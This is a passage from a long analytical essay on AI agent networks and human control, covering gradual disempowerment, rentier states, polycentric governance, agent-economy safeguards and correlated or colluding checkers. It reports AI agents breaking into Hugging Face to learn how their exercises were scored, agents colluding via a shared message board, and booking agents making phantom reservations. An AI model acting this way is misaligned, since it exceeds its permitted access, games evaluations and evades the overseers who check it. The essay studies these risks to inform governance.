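The premise about authority is also true, since no company or state has authority over the whole network. But every AI agent runs on a machine that somebody owns. In Li's study, three-quarters of the agents that had seemed autonomous before Moltbook's shutdown never reappeared, presumably in many cases because nobody reconnected them. A network can also be governed without anyone fully controlling it. Legislatures pass laws for companies even though, as *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) notes, companies and states already act in ways that no individual member can fully control.

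The July attack is the strongest evidence against this reply. OpenAI owned all the agents and the research systems where it was testing them, so this should have been the easiest possible case. Yet the victim cut off the attack first, and for about a week OpenAI didn't know that the attackers were its own agents. The owner of a part can halt it, but may not know that it needs halting. If the 700 agents had belonged to forty companies, as in the port, each owner might have seen only a few agents doing slightly odd things.

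A weaker reply still holds, that owners can halt their parts of the network once they know what those parts are doing. OpenAI began to stop the agents on the day of the alert, and later locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model responsible. But OpenAI warns that models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it. Its developer then cannot switch it off, so halting it depends on whoever runs the machines.

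For large groups of agents, this will often be one of the few companies that dominate cloud computing. A government that wanted to halt a thousand agents in one company's data centres could order that company to do it, but if the agents ran on a thousand home computers in thirty countries, it would first have to find them. The concentration of power in a few companies counts against the displacement claim, and it is also one of the main reasons to think people could still stop such a network.

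## The argument that competition and dependence remove human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over society through many small replacements of human work and judgement, even if no AI sought power and no planetary mind emerged. People can keep the power to stop a system but lose too much by using it. For example, a cloud company could halt a thousand AI agents in an afternoon, but its customers might then move to a rival that kept its agents running.

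Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people for two reasons. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and these institutions also need them as staff, taxpayers and soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove the need for people, and competition would reward whoever replaced them first. People who lost influence in one area would then be less able to defend it in the others, until the change became too difficult to reverse.

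### What institutions need from people

Someone in a rich city can reliably buy coffee from farmers, hauliers and baristas who mostly don't know her. They supply it because she has money, which comes mainly from her wages. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60 per cent of American national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. If AI did her job more cheaply, her wages would go to the AI's owners unless the government redistributed them.

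Earlier machines left people other work to do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may do both. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. People's expectations speed up their replacement, because a student who thinks AI will soon translate better than she can won't train as a translator, and fewer people will then be able to compete with it.

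Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Even a harmful creed needs living believers, so a sect that ruins its followers usually dwindles. AI systems that write, recommend and answer one another's posts might keep such a creed going without human believers. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. What users and journalists wrote about it in early 2023 became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney when given a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that machines can help preserve a pattern.

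The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer but make a smaller share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists reach more people than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Evidence for relative disempowerment does not by itself show that absolute disempowerment will follow.

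### A state that stops living on wages

Imagine a country whose government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, as many rich countries do. Its accountancy firms start to replace staff with AI agents. One firm that refuses has to charge twice as much as its rivals and loses its clients within two years, so the others replace their staff too. Other industries follow. After fifteen years, taxes on wages bring in a tenth of the revenue, and six AI companies provide half.

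The government now has different incentives. It used to gain from every engineer it educated, because engineers paid tax for forty years, but now a university is mainly an expense. A general strike, which once cut deeply into tax revenue, now barely affects it. But the six companies can threaten to move their data centres abroad, so the finance minister takes their calls first. They can also spend money to change laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

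Voters respond by electing a party that taxes the six companies and pays everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payments solve the economic problem, but citizens now depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them. If a later government cuts the payments, people can protest. Earlier rulers had to worry that the police would refuse to attack their own neighbours, but a government with patrol robots does not.

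Eventually a new party wins on a promise to bring back human workers. By then few people under forty have practised accountancy or engineering, the six companies' taxes pay for pensions, and neighbouring countries that kept their AI can undercut anything the returning workers make. The party therefore drops its promise. The country still holds elections, but voters can no longer use them to bring back human workers.

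### Oil states as a test

Some governments already depend on revenue that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, using rentier states as a warning. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But it also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average.

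Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In a 2011 study of countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenue that had largely gone to foreign companies. If they are right, their finding supports Kulveit and colleagues, because oil money can free a government from depending on taxpayers only once the government receives it.

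Kuwait fits the mild version of the argument well. Its government gets most of its revenue from oil, and foreigners do most private-sector work. Kuwaitis long had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. Citizens kept their subsidies after losing their vote for parliament. Earlier emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, and it returned both times, so this loss may not be permanent.

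Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. These cases suggest that oil income makes it easier for rulers to ignore citizens but doesn't guarantee that they will. They may understate the danger from AI, because an oil state still needs human doctors, clerks and soldiers.

### Companies that trade with one another

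The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies four years earlier. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make deals faster than those that don't, so nearly all adopt it. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another. Critch calls them a "production web" because together they can make everything they need without outside input.

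At first people benefit. Goods become very cheap, and workers leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts have no grounds to act against them, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies' own boards are no longer sure whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time people try to stop the companies, they depend on them too much to succeed. The machines keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

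Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In one the companies abandon the banks, and in another the banks automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition pushes towards faster production in every version. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive as a group even if someone wanders off or different people take the lead. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, and Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure.

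The weak point of the story is that it isn't obvious why an automated manager would stop serving the shareholders. They need food and air, so a company that served them would protect farmland and the atmosphere. One possible answer is that each board tells its software to act faster because the other boards have done so, although all of them would prefer to slow down together. An agreement or a law could then solve the problem. Another possible answer is that the software's goal never quite matched the owners' interests. Critch's story fits the second answer better, since he says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training. The production web is therefore not a clean example of disaster without misaligned AI.

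### Reverse adaptation and the technosphere

People worried about technology reshaping its users long before AI agents existed. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, multiple-choice tests for college entrance were meant to support education but were starting to change its goals. American teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't measure it.

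Winner found five patterns in large technical systems. Their managers control the markets they sell in, influence the politicians who should regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one is complete, stimulate demand for what they supply, and announce crises that justify further growth. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed one project after another to keep its teams together. Power companies warned of an energy crisis while advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity.

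Winner didn't think that technology had lost all connection with human wants, or that these patterns occurred everywhere. He expected them to become more important as large systems spread, and suggested testing this by examining how much of the American federal budget followed them, but he didn't carry out the test. He also rejected the French thinker Jacques Ellul's forecast that the state would eventually control every technical system from one centre. Winner thought several powerful systems, each with its own requirements, would probably resist such a takeover.

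Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe people who know what they want and lose the means to get it. In Winner's account, people's wants change too, which makes the loss harder to notice. If people come to want whatever the system supplies, they will seem to be in control, like a prisoner who wants only what the guards allow. Every society shapes its members' wants, which Winner acknowledged as a difficulty for his account. He answered that companies now do this far more deliberately than anyone did before, but people can't tell from that alone which wants to distrust.

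The American earth scientist Peter Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, looked at technology on the scale of the planet. He called large-scale technology the "technosphere", counted people among its parts, and proposed six rules for how it works. Four of them bear on control:

- **Impotence.** Most people can't significantly influence large technological systems.
- **Control.** Nobody can control a technological system that has more behaviours than they have themselves.
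- **Performance.** Most people must do some of the work that keeps the technosphere running.
- **Provision.** The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

The trading pause in Chicago is a counterexample to the rule of control, which resembles the strong form of Ashby's law that Heylighen and Joslyn rejected. The rule of impotence is more plausible, but it is about individuals. No single person could have saved the ozone layer, yet governments acting together cut the gases that were destroying it. *Forms of Agency in the Earth System*, an article on an Oregon State University blog, describes this as a new kind of collective agency, but adds that humanity has so far been better at causing changes on that scale than at reversing them.

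Haff's last two rules, performance and provision, together come close to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. The most natural explanation for the rule of provision, that the technosphere must provide for people, is that it can't run without their work. If machines did that work, the rule of performance would no longer hold, and the rule of provision would lose its main support. Haff presented provision as a rule of the system, but it may hold only while the system depends on human workers.

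### Votes, shares and the cost of keeping people

One objection is that people don't need to be useful if they have rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to the concern that such corporations might disempower humanity. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI and support those who lose their jobs. Such taxes might even do less damage than taxes on wages, because people may work less when their pay is taxed, while an AI may not prefer leisure to work.

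This is a good reply to the claim that people would become powerless as soon as they stopped working, since voters in the imaginary country did get their generous income. It is weaker over the long run because it depends on governments continuing to respect votes when they no longer need the voters. Kuwait's emir had little need of his citizens' taxes or labour when he dissolved their parliament. People are therefore safest if they use their votes early to build protections, while they still have other leverage.

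People could also live on what they own, but Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power in times of rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. This could happen again. Suppose all investments return 10 per cent a year, AI-run companies reinvest everything, and a family spends 4 percentage points of its return and reinvests the other 6. After thirty years the family is almost six times as rich, but the companies have grown more than seventeenfold, so the family's wealth relative to theirs has fallen by about two-thirds.

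The aristocrats' decline is evidence only of relative disempowerment, since many of them kept their houses and few went hungry. Ownership would also protect only the people who have it, and in the United States the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of household-held shares.

Growth might mean that supporting everyone else takes only a small share of resources. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts this point but uses a bargaining model to show its limits. In the model, mutual advantage protects people only while what the AI would lose without their help, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose the AI would lose 8 units without people's help and 5 in a conflict, and people need 10. They are safe because 13 is more than 10. If machines take over most of the work and the first figure falls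 to 1, the total is 6 and people are no longer safe. Growth could make them safe again by reducing the share they need to 2.

But people need land, food and energy, and an AI that could outbid them for these would leave them with fewer resources to support themselves. An AI that didn't need people might still want what they had, so they couldn't count on it to leave them alone. The model treats AI as a single party with its own wants, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues don't have to make. Ordinary companies bidding for land to build data centres could push up its price in the same way.

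### Laws, strikes and the timing of resistance

States have restrained competition before. In 1847 the British Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours. A mill owner who cut hours alone might have lost business to his competitors, but the law applied to them too. Opponents predicted that foreign mills would ruin the industry, but it kept growing for decades.

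Kulveit and colleagues propose similar restraints, such as taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. A treaty could prevent that, as one did for gases that harm ozone, but countries have far more to gain from cheaper AI workers and soldiers than they had from better refrigerator gases.

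The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that such changes provoke. He finds it historically implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

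Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. The upheaval might stop the gradual loss of human influence, redirect it or do serious damage of its own, so if he is right, the future is less predictable but not necessarily safer.

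The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken them all. But they don't explain why people would wait until then to resist. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and their next contract protected them against fully automated ports. The strike supports Jedlička, because the workers saw the threat coming and organised against it, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because it worked only because the ports couldn't operate without the strikers. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and neither side has shown whether resistance would come early enough.

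### A few owners or none

Another objection is that the owners of AI might not lose any influence. If fifty people could still redirect the whole economy, it would not have escaped human control, although nearly everyone else would have lost their influence over it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* makes a related point, that keeping AI under control may only move the problem from the machines to the people who control them. A worker who can't afford rent may not care whether a few owners control the economy or nobody does, but the remedies differ. People can vote out, sue or overthrow fifty owners, but overthrowing them would achieve little if they couldn't change the system.

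Kulveit and colleagues grant that AI may concentrate power in a few hands, but they think people could lose much of it altogether. That depends on whether owners can change what their companies do without losing them. Suppose the head of an AI company decides to spend half its profits on public parks. If she has a monopoly, she can probably do it. If she has three equally strong rivals who reinvest everything, she may soon lose the company. Moving from monopoly to fierce competition therefore makes rule by a few less likely, but makes it more likely that nobody can control what happens.

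### Depending on a system without obeying it

People have depended on electricity and markets for generations and still make choices. Winner wrote that he voted for the power company's entire network every time he switched on his electric typewriter, but he could still decide what to type. Voters can also make a power company close a coal plant. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegation alone doesn't disempower anyone, and each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence.

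This objection is strong against anyone who thinks all dependence means giving up control. But a power company still needs human engineers and paying customers, and electricity plays no part in writing the laws that govern its use. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI may help write, carry out and interpret laws, and that officials may need more AI to check its decisions. Dependence becomes more dangerous when people can no longer judge a system without its help, because they may not know they have a reason to replace it.

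### Measurements and forecasts

Each premise has some support, but the later ones rest increasingly on forecasts.

| Premise | What people have observed | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Some oil states ignore their citizens more easily, though researchers dispute how general this is | Governments that needed nobody would stop serving the public |
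| AI can replace what people contribute | AI agents do some of the work that people used to do | AI will replace nearly all workers, officials and soldiers |
| Competition rewards those who replace people first | Companies copy rivals that cut costs, but laws have restrained them | States will fail to restrain competition across borders |
| Lost influence spreads from one area to others | Industries such as tobacco have turned money into political influence | It will spread faster than people can organise |
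| Going back becomes too costly | Ports, offices and schools are hard to change quickly | No realistic way back will remain |

Kulveit and colleagues' figures for wages and consumption show how much the economy still relies on people, but they don't show a decline. In another official measure, which covers only American businesses outside farming, labour's share of output fell from roughly 64 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in the early 2010s. Language models can't have caused that fall, because it came before them. The worldwide decline of democracy since 2005 isn't evidence that AI is replacing citizens either, because politicians caused most of it by familiar methods such as censorship.

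Forecasts of the end result are personal judgements, because no measurement so far gives a probability for it. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand the Earth over to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before the last tasks disappear. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore fit both this model and the view that AI is simply making workers more valuable. Economists could begin to separate the two by checking whether employers still create new tasks that only people can do, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

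## The argument that spreading power out keeps it under control

If nobody runs a network, perhaps nobody can redirect it, and competition may push people out of it altogether. Other writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of a ruler. They think power is safest when many people and organisations each hold a little of it, and their case has four premises:

1. Many centres of decision can watch and restrain one another.
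2. When one centre makes a mistake, others can notice and correct it.
3. No single fault or tyrant can take over the whole.
4. People still do some of the work and make some of the decisions, so the system can't run without them.

If all four hold, a system with many centres is more likely to stay under human control than a system with one.

Suppose twenty towns pump water from the same underground basin. If one town takes too much, its neighbours' wells run low and they complain. If its engineers misread the water level, other towns' measurements expose the mistake. A corrupt mayor can misuse one town's pumps but not the other nineteen towns' pumps. Every town also needs engineers to run its pumps and residents to pay for them. If one company ran all the pumps, a single bad director or faulty gauge could lead it to empty the basin.

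### Heylighen's optimism

Critics have often suspected the superorganism theory of promoting totalitarian rule. Heylighen replied in 2007 that the Soviet Union was nothing like an organism, because it lacked feedback. Its planners issued orders with little regard for the results, and couldn't work out how many shoes people needed. He took this point from Turchin, a cyberneticist and Soviet dissident.

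Others fear a collective without a ruler, in which everybody thinks alike, as the Borg do in *Star Trek*. Heylighen answers that, by Ashby's law, a society copes better with trouble if it lets its members choose their own paths. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants stray from the trail.

These replies give good reasons to think that a tyrannical or uniform society would work badly, but such a society can still last, as the Soviet Union did for almost seventy years. A government may also encourage variety where it is useful, as among engineers, and suppress it elsewhere, as among voters.

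Heylighen later became even more hopeful. In *Return to Eden* (2013), he expected that within a few decades a global brain would have whatever knowledge people needed to solve their problems, supply almost anything at negligible cost, and aim for the greatest happiness of the greatest number. His summary, *The Global Brain*, calls this scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it to balance predictions of doom.

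Heylighen also named four dangers along the way. Failures could cascade through a closely connected world, delusions could spread like parasites, people could lose abilities through passive living, and rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. Cascades and lost abilities most directly threaten the case for spreading power out, because faults can spread beyond where they start, and people who have forgotten how to do a job can't check whether a machine is doing it well. He hoped that precautions, including a "global immune system", would prevent the worst.

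Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds a reason not to expect an AI tyrant. Living things must keep themselves going, and evolution has given them a drive to survive and compete. Language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so he thinks they have no motive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone. But an AI agent can do harm without such a motive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their exercises were scored. Even if Heylighen is right about AI, a person could still use it to become a tyrant.

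### Police forces and wells

Elinor Ostrom gathered some of the best field evidence for dividing power. In 1961 her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues had described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", meaning they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers at the time thought this wasteful and wanted to merge small police forces into large ones. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had their own small police departments with similar ones patrolled by the city's large force. The small departments did as well or better on most measures. She accepted that some services, such as crime laboratories, suit a larger scale.

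*Governing the Commons* describes a real case like that of the twenty towns. Cities and companies near Los Angeles were pumping more water from the Raymond Basin than nature replaced, and in 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other users. The parties negotiated a settlement in which everyone cut back in proportion, and the court imposed it on a company that refused to sign. An official called a watermaster has since measured each user's pumping and published the figures, so users can see whether the others are keeping to the agreement.

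No single body manages everything in the basin, but users could trust the agreement partly because a court could enforce it. Ostrom's evidence therefore supports many overlapping centres backed by a public authority much more than it supports a network without one.

### Services and roles

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI. People want particular tasks done, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge. A separate AI service could do each task within a fixed budget and then stop. Together, these services could do everything people expect of a superintelligent machine, including developing new services, without forming a single agent with long-term plans. For a bridge, one service could propose designs, others could look for weaknesses, and an engineer could choose a design.

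The services would stay separate only if people kept them separate. An agent that completes a whole task saves its user trouble, and companies now sell many such agents. Services may also combine into a system with abilities that none of them has alone, a possibility that Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial report. A network that could do this in enough fields would have general intelligence, perhaps before anyone noticed. Like Schneider, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that checking each agent separately wouldn't show that the whole system was safe.

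Evans and colleagues also expect intelligence to grow through combination, in a "plural, social" explosion. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from social changes, such as larger primate groups, language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts belonged to a system that was more intelligent than he was. They see the same pattern in AI models that reason before they answer, because this reasoning often takes the form of a debate between several points of view. When the researchers strengthened these debates, the models became more accurate on hard problems.

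Evans and colleagues conclude that people should put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. Companies often train a model by having people rate its answers, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents, and propose "institutional alignment" instead. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour ministry's AI could check a company's hiring program for discrimination, while a court's AI checked whether the government's own risk assessments were constitutional. People would fill some of the roles, and no person or machine would regulate itself.

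The comparison with a court is useful but incomplete. A court can survive a change of judge, but somebody outside the courtroom must be able to remove a corrupt one. Giving two programs different roles doesn't make them independent. If the judge, the lawyer and the jury were all copies of one model, they might overlook the same evidence. Evans and colleagues report no trial of institutional alignment, so the case for it still rests mainly on comparisons with human institutions.

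### One good system or many

An alternative is to build one AI system with good aims and let it manage everything, which might seem easier to make safe than many systems that can deadlock, collude or race one another. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and other programs that react to it. They call a system "solipsistic" if its makers train it as though its arrival would not change the world.

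In one hypothetical case, three reservation services in San Francisco have AI systems that learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. By the end of the evening, each system has done what its owner wanted, but hundreds of people can't get dinner even though officially full restaurants have empty tables.

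Trivedi and colleagues doubt that any system, however intelligent, could avoid this by predicting everyone's reactions. The system's arrival creates situations that have never occurred, and people who know it is predicting them may change their behaviour as a result. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't give people a say in the outcome. The researchers therefore recommend testing AI systems against opponents that adapt, designing institutions along with the systems, and preserving people's ability to decide.

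A single system is also a single point of failure, because if its aims are slightly wrong, no rival can expose the mistake. This is a strong argument against relying on one system. But Trivedi and colleagues grant that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing", and the restaurants illustrate this, since none of the several systems involved corrected the others.

### Rules for an economy of agents

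Most of the proposals by Tomašev and colleagues concern such rules. They suggest four layers of protection for a market in which AI agents deal with one another. The port where forty companies' booking agents sent the lorries to the wrong terminals shows what each layer might do.

| Layer | Purpose | What it might mean at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | To reward safe behaviour and limit damage | Every agent has an identity tied to its legal owner, and a sudden surge of bookings triggers a pause |
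| Safety of each agent | To keep unreliable agents out | An agent must pass tests and have a working off switch before it may book |
| Monitoring | To find new kinds of failure | Independent inspectors look for groups of agents that have begun to act as one |
| Regulation | To make people answerable | A haulier pays for the damage its agent does, and no company may control too many agents |

Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to deposit money before taking on a risky job. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. A pause could start with higher fees or slower service for a few agents and stop the whole market only if that failed. They would keep some of the triggers secret, as auditors do, because agents might learn to stay just below any limit they knew about.

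Competition could undermine these rules. Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They also propose that people approve important actions, but one agent or many could submit more requests than people could read.

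Rules could also make the market fairer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same budget of a special currency, which their agents would spend at auctions for shared resources. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 70 for a night of computing, and Ben's pays 60 for access to a set of medical data. The paper takes its standard of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result is fair if neither Ana nor Ben would rather have the other's purchase and remaining credits.

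People with equal budgets can still have unequal agents, and early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Someone could also claim many budgets under false names, so the scheme needs a way to prove that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan. The body that ran those checks would itself hold considerable power.

Tomašev and colleagues also want some separation between the agents' economy and the human economy, so that a crash in one need not spread to the other. No company can create that separation alone, because it depends on what all the others do. The researchers expect that, unless people act together, a vast economy of agents will develop by accident and be closely tied to the human one. Somebody would therefore have to organise the decentralised market and make its members follow the rules.

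### Checkers that share a fault

Several checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust if the failures were "largely uncorrelated". Suppose agents submit 10,000 faulty payment orders, and each checker misses one in ten. The table shows how many orders get past every checker.

| | One checker | Three checkers | Ten checkers |
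|---|---|---|---|
| The checkers make independent errors | 1,000 | 10 | Practically none |
| The checkers share half of their errors | 1,000 | About 500 | About 500 |
| The checkers are identical | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, 500 of the orders have a fault that none of the checkers can recognise. Each checker also misses another 500 through errors of its own, but three checkers will all miss the same order this way only once or twice. Adding more checkers then achieves almost nothing, because the 500 unrecognisable orders always get through.

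Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one model, which would help them coordinate and reduce conflicts. If the checkers were copies too, they would be close to the bottom row. Buying them from different companies may not be enough. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had made them.

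A fault in one company's software can also disrupt many organisations that all use it, even if they have separate owners and managers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to cancel flights, operations and payments that day.

In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that relying on the same program can do harm even when nothing crashes. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants, and each can use its own recruiter or a ranking program that is more accurate than either recruiter. In some cases each firm does better with the program, whatever the other firm does, but they would hire better people overall if both used their recruiters. If both use the program, the firm that chooses second picks from the same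 ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have given a second opinion. A society can therefore lose the benefit of independent judgement even when every firm chooses sensibly.

Human checkers can lose their independence too. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals in which junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, while senior radiologists get out of practice. The doctors then catch fewer of the errors that the system misses, and the system learns from their approval. The doctors are still involved, but they have almost stopped acting as a check on the system.

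In an interview on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Heylighen said that people in a global brain would have "as much (or as little)" freedom as they want. Those who didn't want to decide something could follow its recommendation. This is convenient for each person, but if most people follow the same recommendations most of the time, few are left who would notice a bad one.

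### Checkers that work together

Checks also fail if the parties collude, as AI agents did in the market experiments and in the July attack on Hugging Face. Drexler thought people could prevent collusion by using different systems with opposing tasks and no shared memory. But the agents in the July attack set up their own shared message board, which suggests that preventing collusion is harder than it sounds.

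Making dealings more transparent doesn't always help. Trivedi and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on repeated dealings with partners one can recognise, reward and punish, and that AI agents often lack these conditions because their owners can retrain them or hide behind other companies. But members of a cartel also need to recognise and punish one another. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices concrete firms actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, probably because each firm could see its rivals' discounts. An overseer may therefore need to see more of the market than its members do.

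### One system ahead of the rest

Power can't be spread out if one system takes most of it first. A speaker in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), in the same volume as Heylighen's essay on Eden, raised this objection to a paper about a benevolent global brain. The speaker thought the paper made the idea plausible but saw no strong argument that it was likely. Single AI systems, the speaker said, might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain had time to emerge.

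Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on constant, rich interaction with the outside world, so a closed machine couldn't become superhuman by improving itself. He argued that only a network of people, computers and other technologies could become superhuman. This is a fair point about closed machines, but the leading AI companies build systems that constantly deal with customers, write software and use tools, and one company could own a large enough network to pull ahead of everyone else.

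Heylighen's own argument against rival blocs gives a reason to worry that power won't stay spread out. If small leads grow into wide gaps between countries, they could do so between AI companies too. The debates that Evans and colleagues found inside AI models don't remove this worry, because a single company can own a thousand agents that disagree with one another.

The objection doesn't show that central control would be safer. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of that name, agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence could follow human-level AI within years. But he criticises the idea of restricting advanced AI to a small, government-approved group, and thinks Bostrom often treats the worst outcome as likely after showing only that it is possible. A small group with the world's only advanced AI would have the concentrated power that spreading power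 out is meant to prevent.

A better response is to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxes on excessive computing power and extra inspections of owners or groups of agents that gather too much influence. These measures would work only if someone could impose them on the leader before it became strong enough to refuse.

### An authority that people can replace

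Heylighen conceded in 2007 that society needs some form of government. Markets produce speculative bubbles and pollution, and replacing one seller with another doesn't help, because these problems come from how the whole market reacts. Only something outside the market, such as a government, can impose taxes or rules on everyone in it. He added that people can vote out a government that does this badly, "unlike the global market".

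He even saw an advantage in centralizing control, because people can then examine and improve it more easily. A cell, for example, keeps its instructions in its DNA, where evolution can act on small changes. This concession weakens his forecast that hierarchies will decline, since a body that can tax every firm is a political hierarchy. It also means that a network could be diverse, efficient and free of tyrants even if no one could correct it.

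Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar position starting from their decentralised market, which needs some central machinery to register agents, enforce rules and order pauses. They warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture that machinery and switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

A mixed design would leave most decisions to many separate centres and give a public authority a few strong powers over all of them. At the port, the companies would still choose their own agents and routes. The authority could pause bookings, expel an agent, publish what went wrong and break up a company that controlled too many agents. Courts could overrule the authority, and voters could replace the government that appointed its head. Similarly, in the Raymond Basin, the users run their own wells but can't ignore the court.

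Voters would need to be able to replace officials' sources of information as well as the officials themselves. Suppose the port authority rents its monitoring software from the company whose agents handle most of the bookings. A new minister could dismiss the head of the authority, but the next head would rely on the same software for information about the port. The authority therefore needs a second source of information, and staff who can work without the company's help. Staff need practice to keep such skills. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their ability to take over in an emergency.

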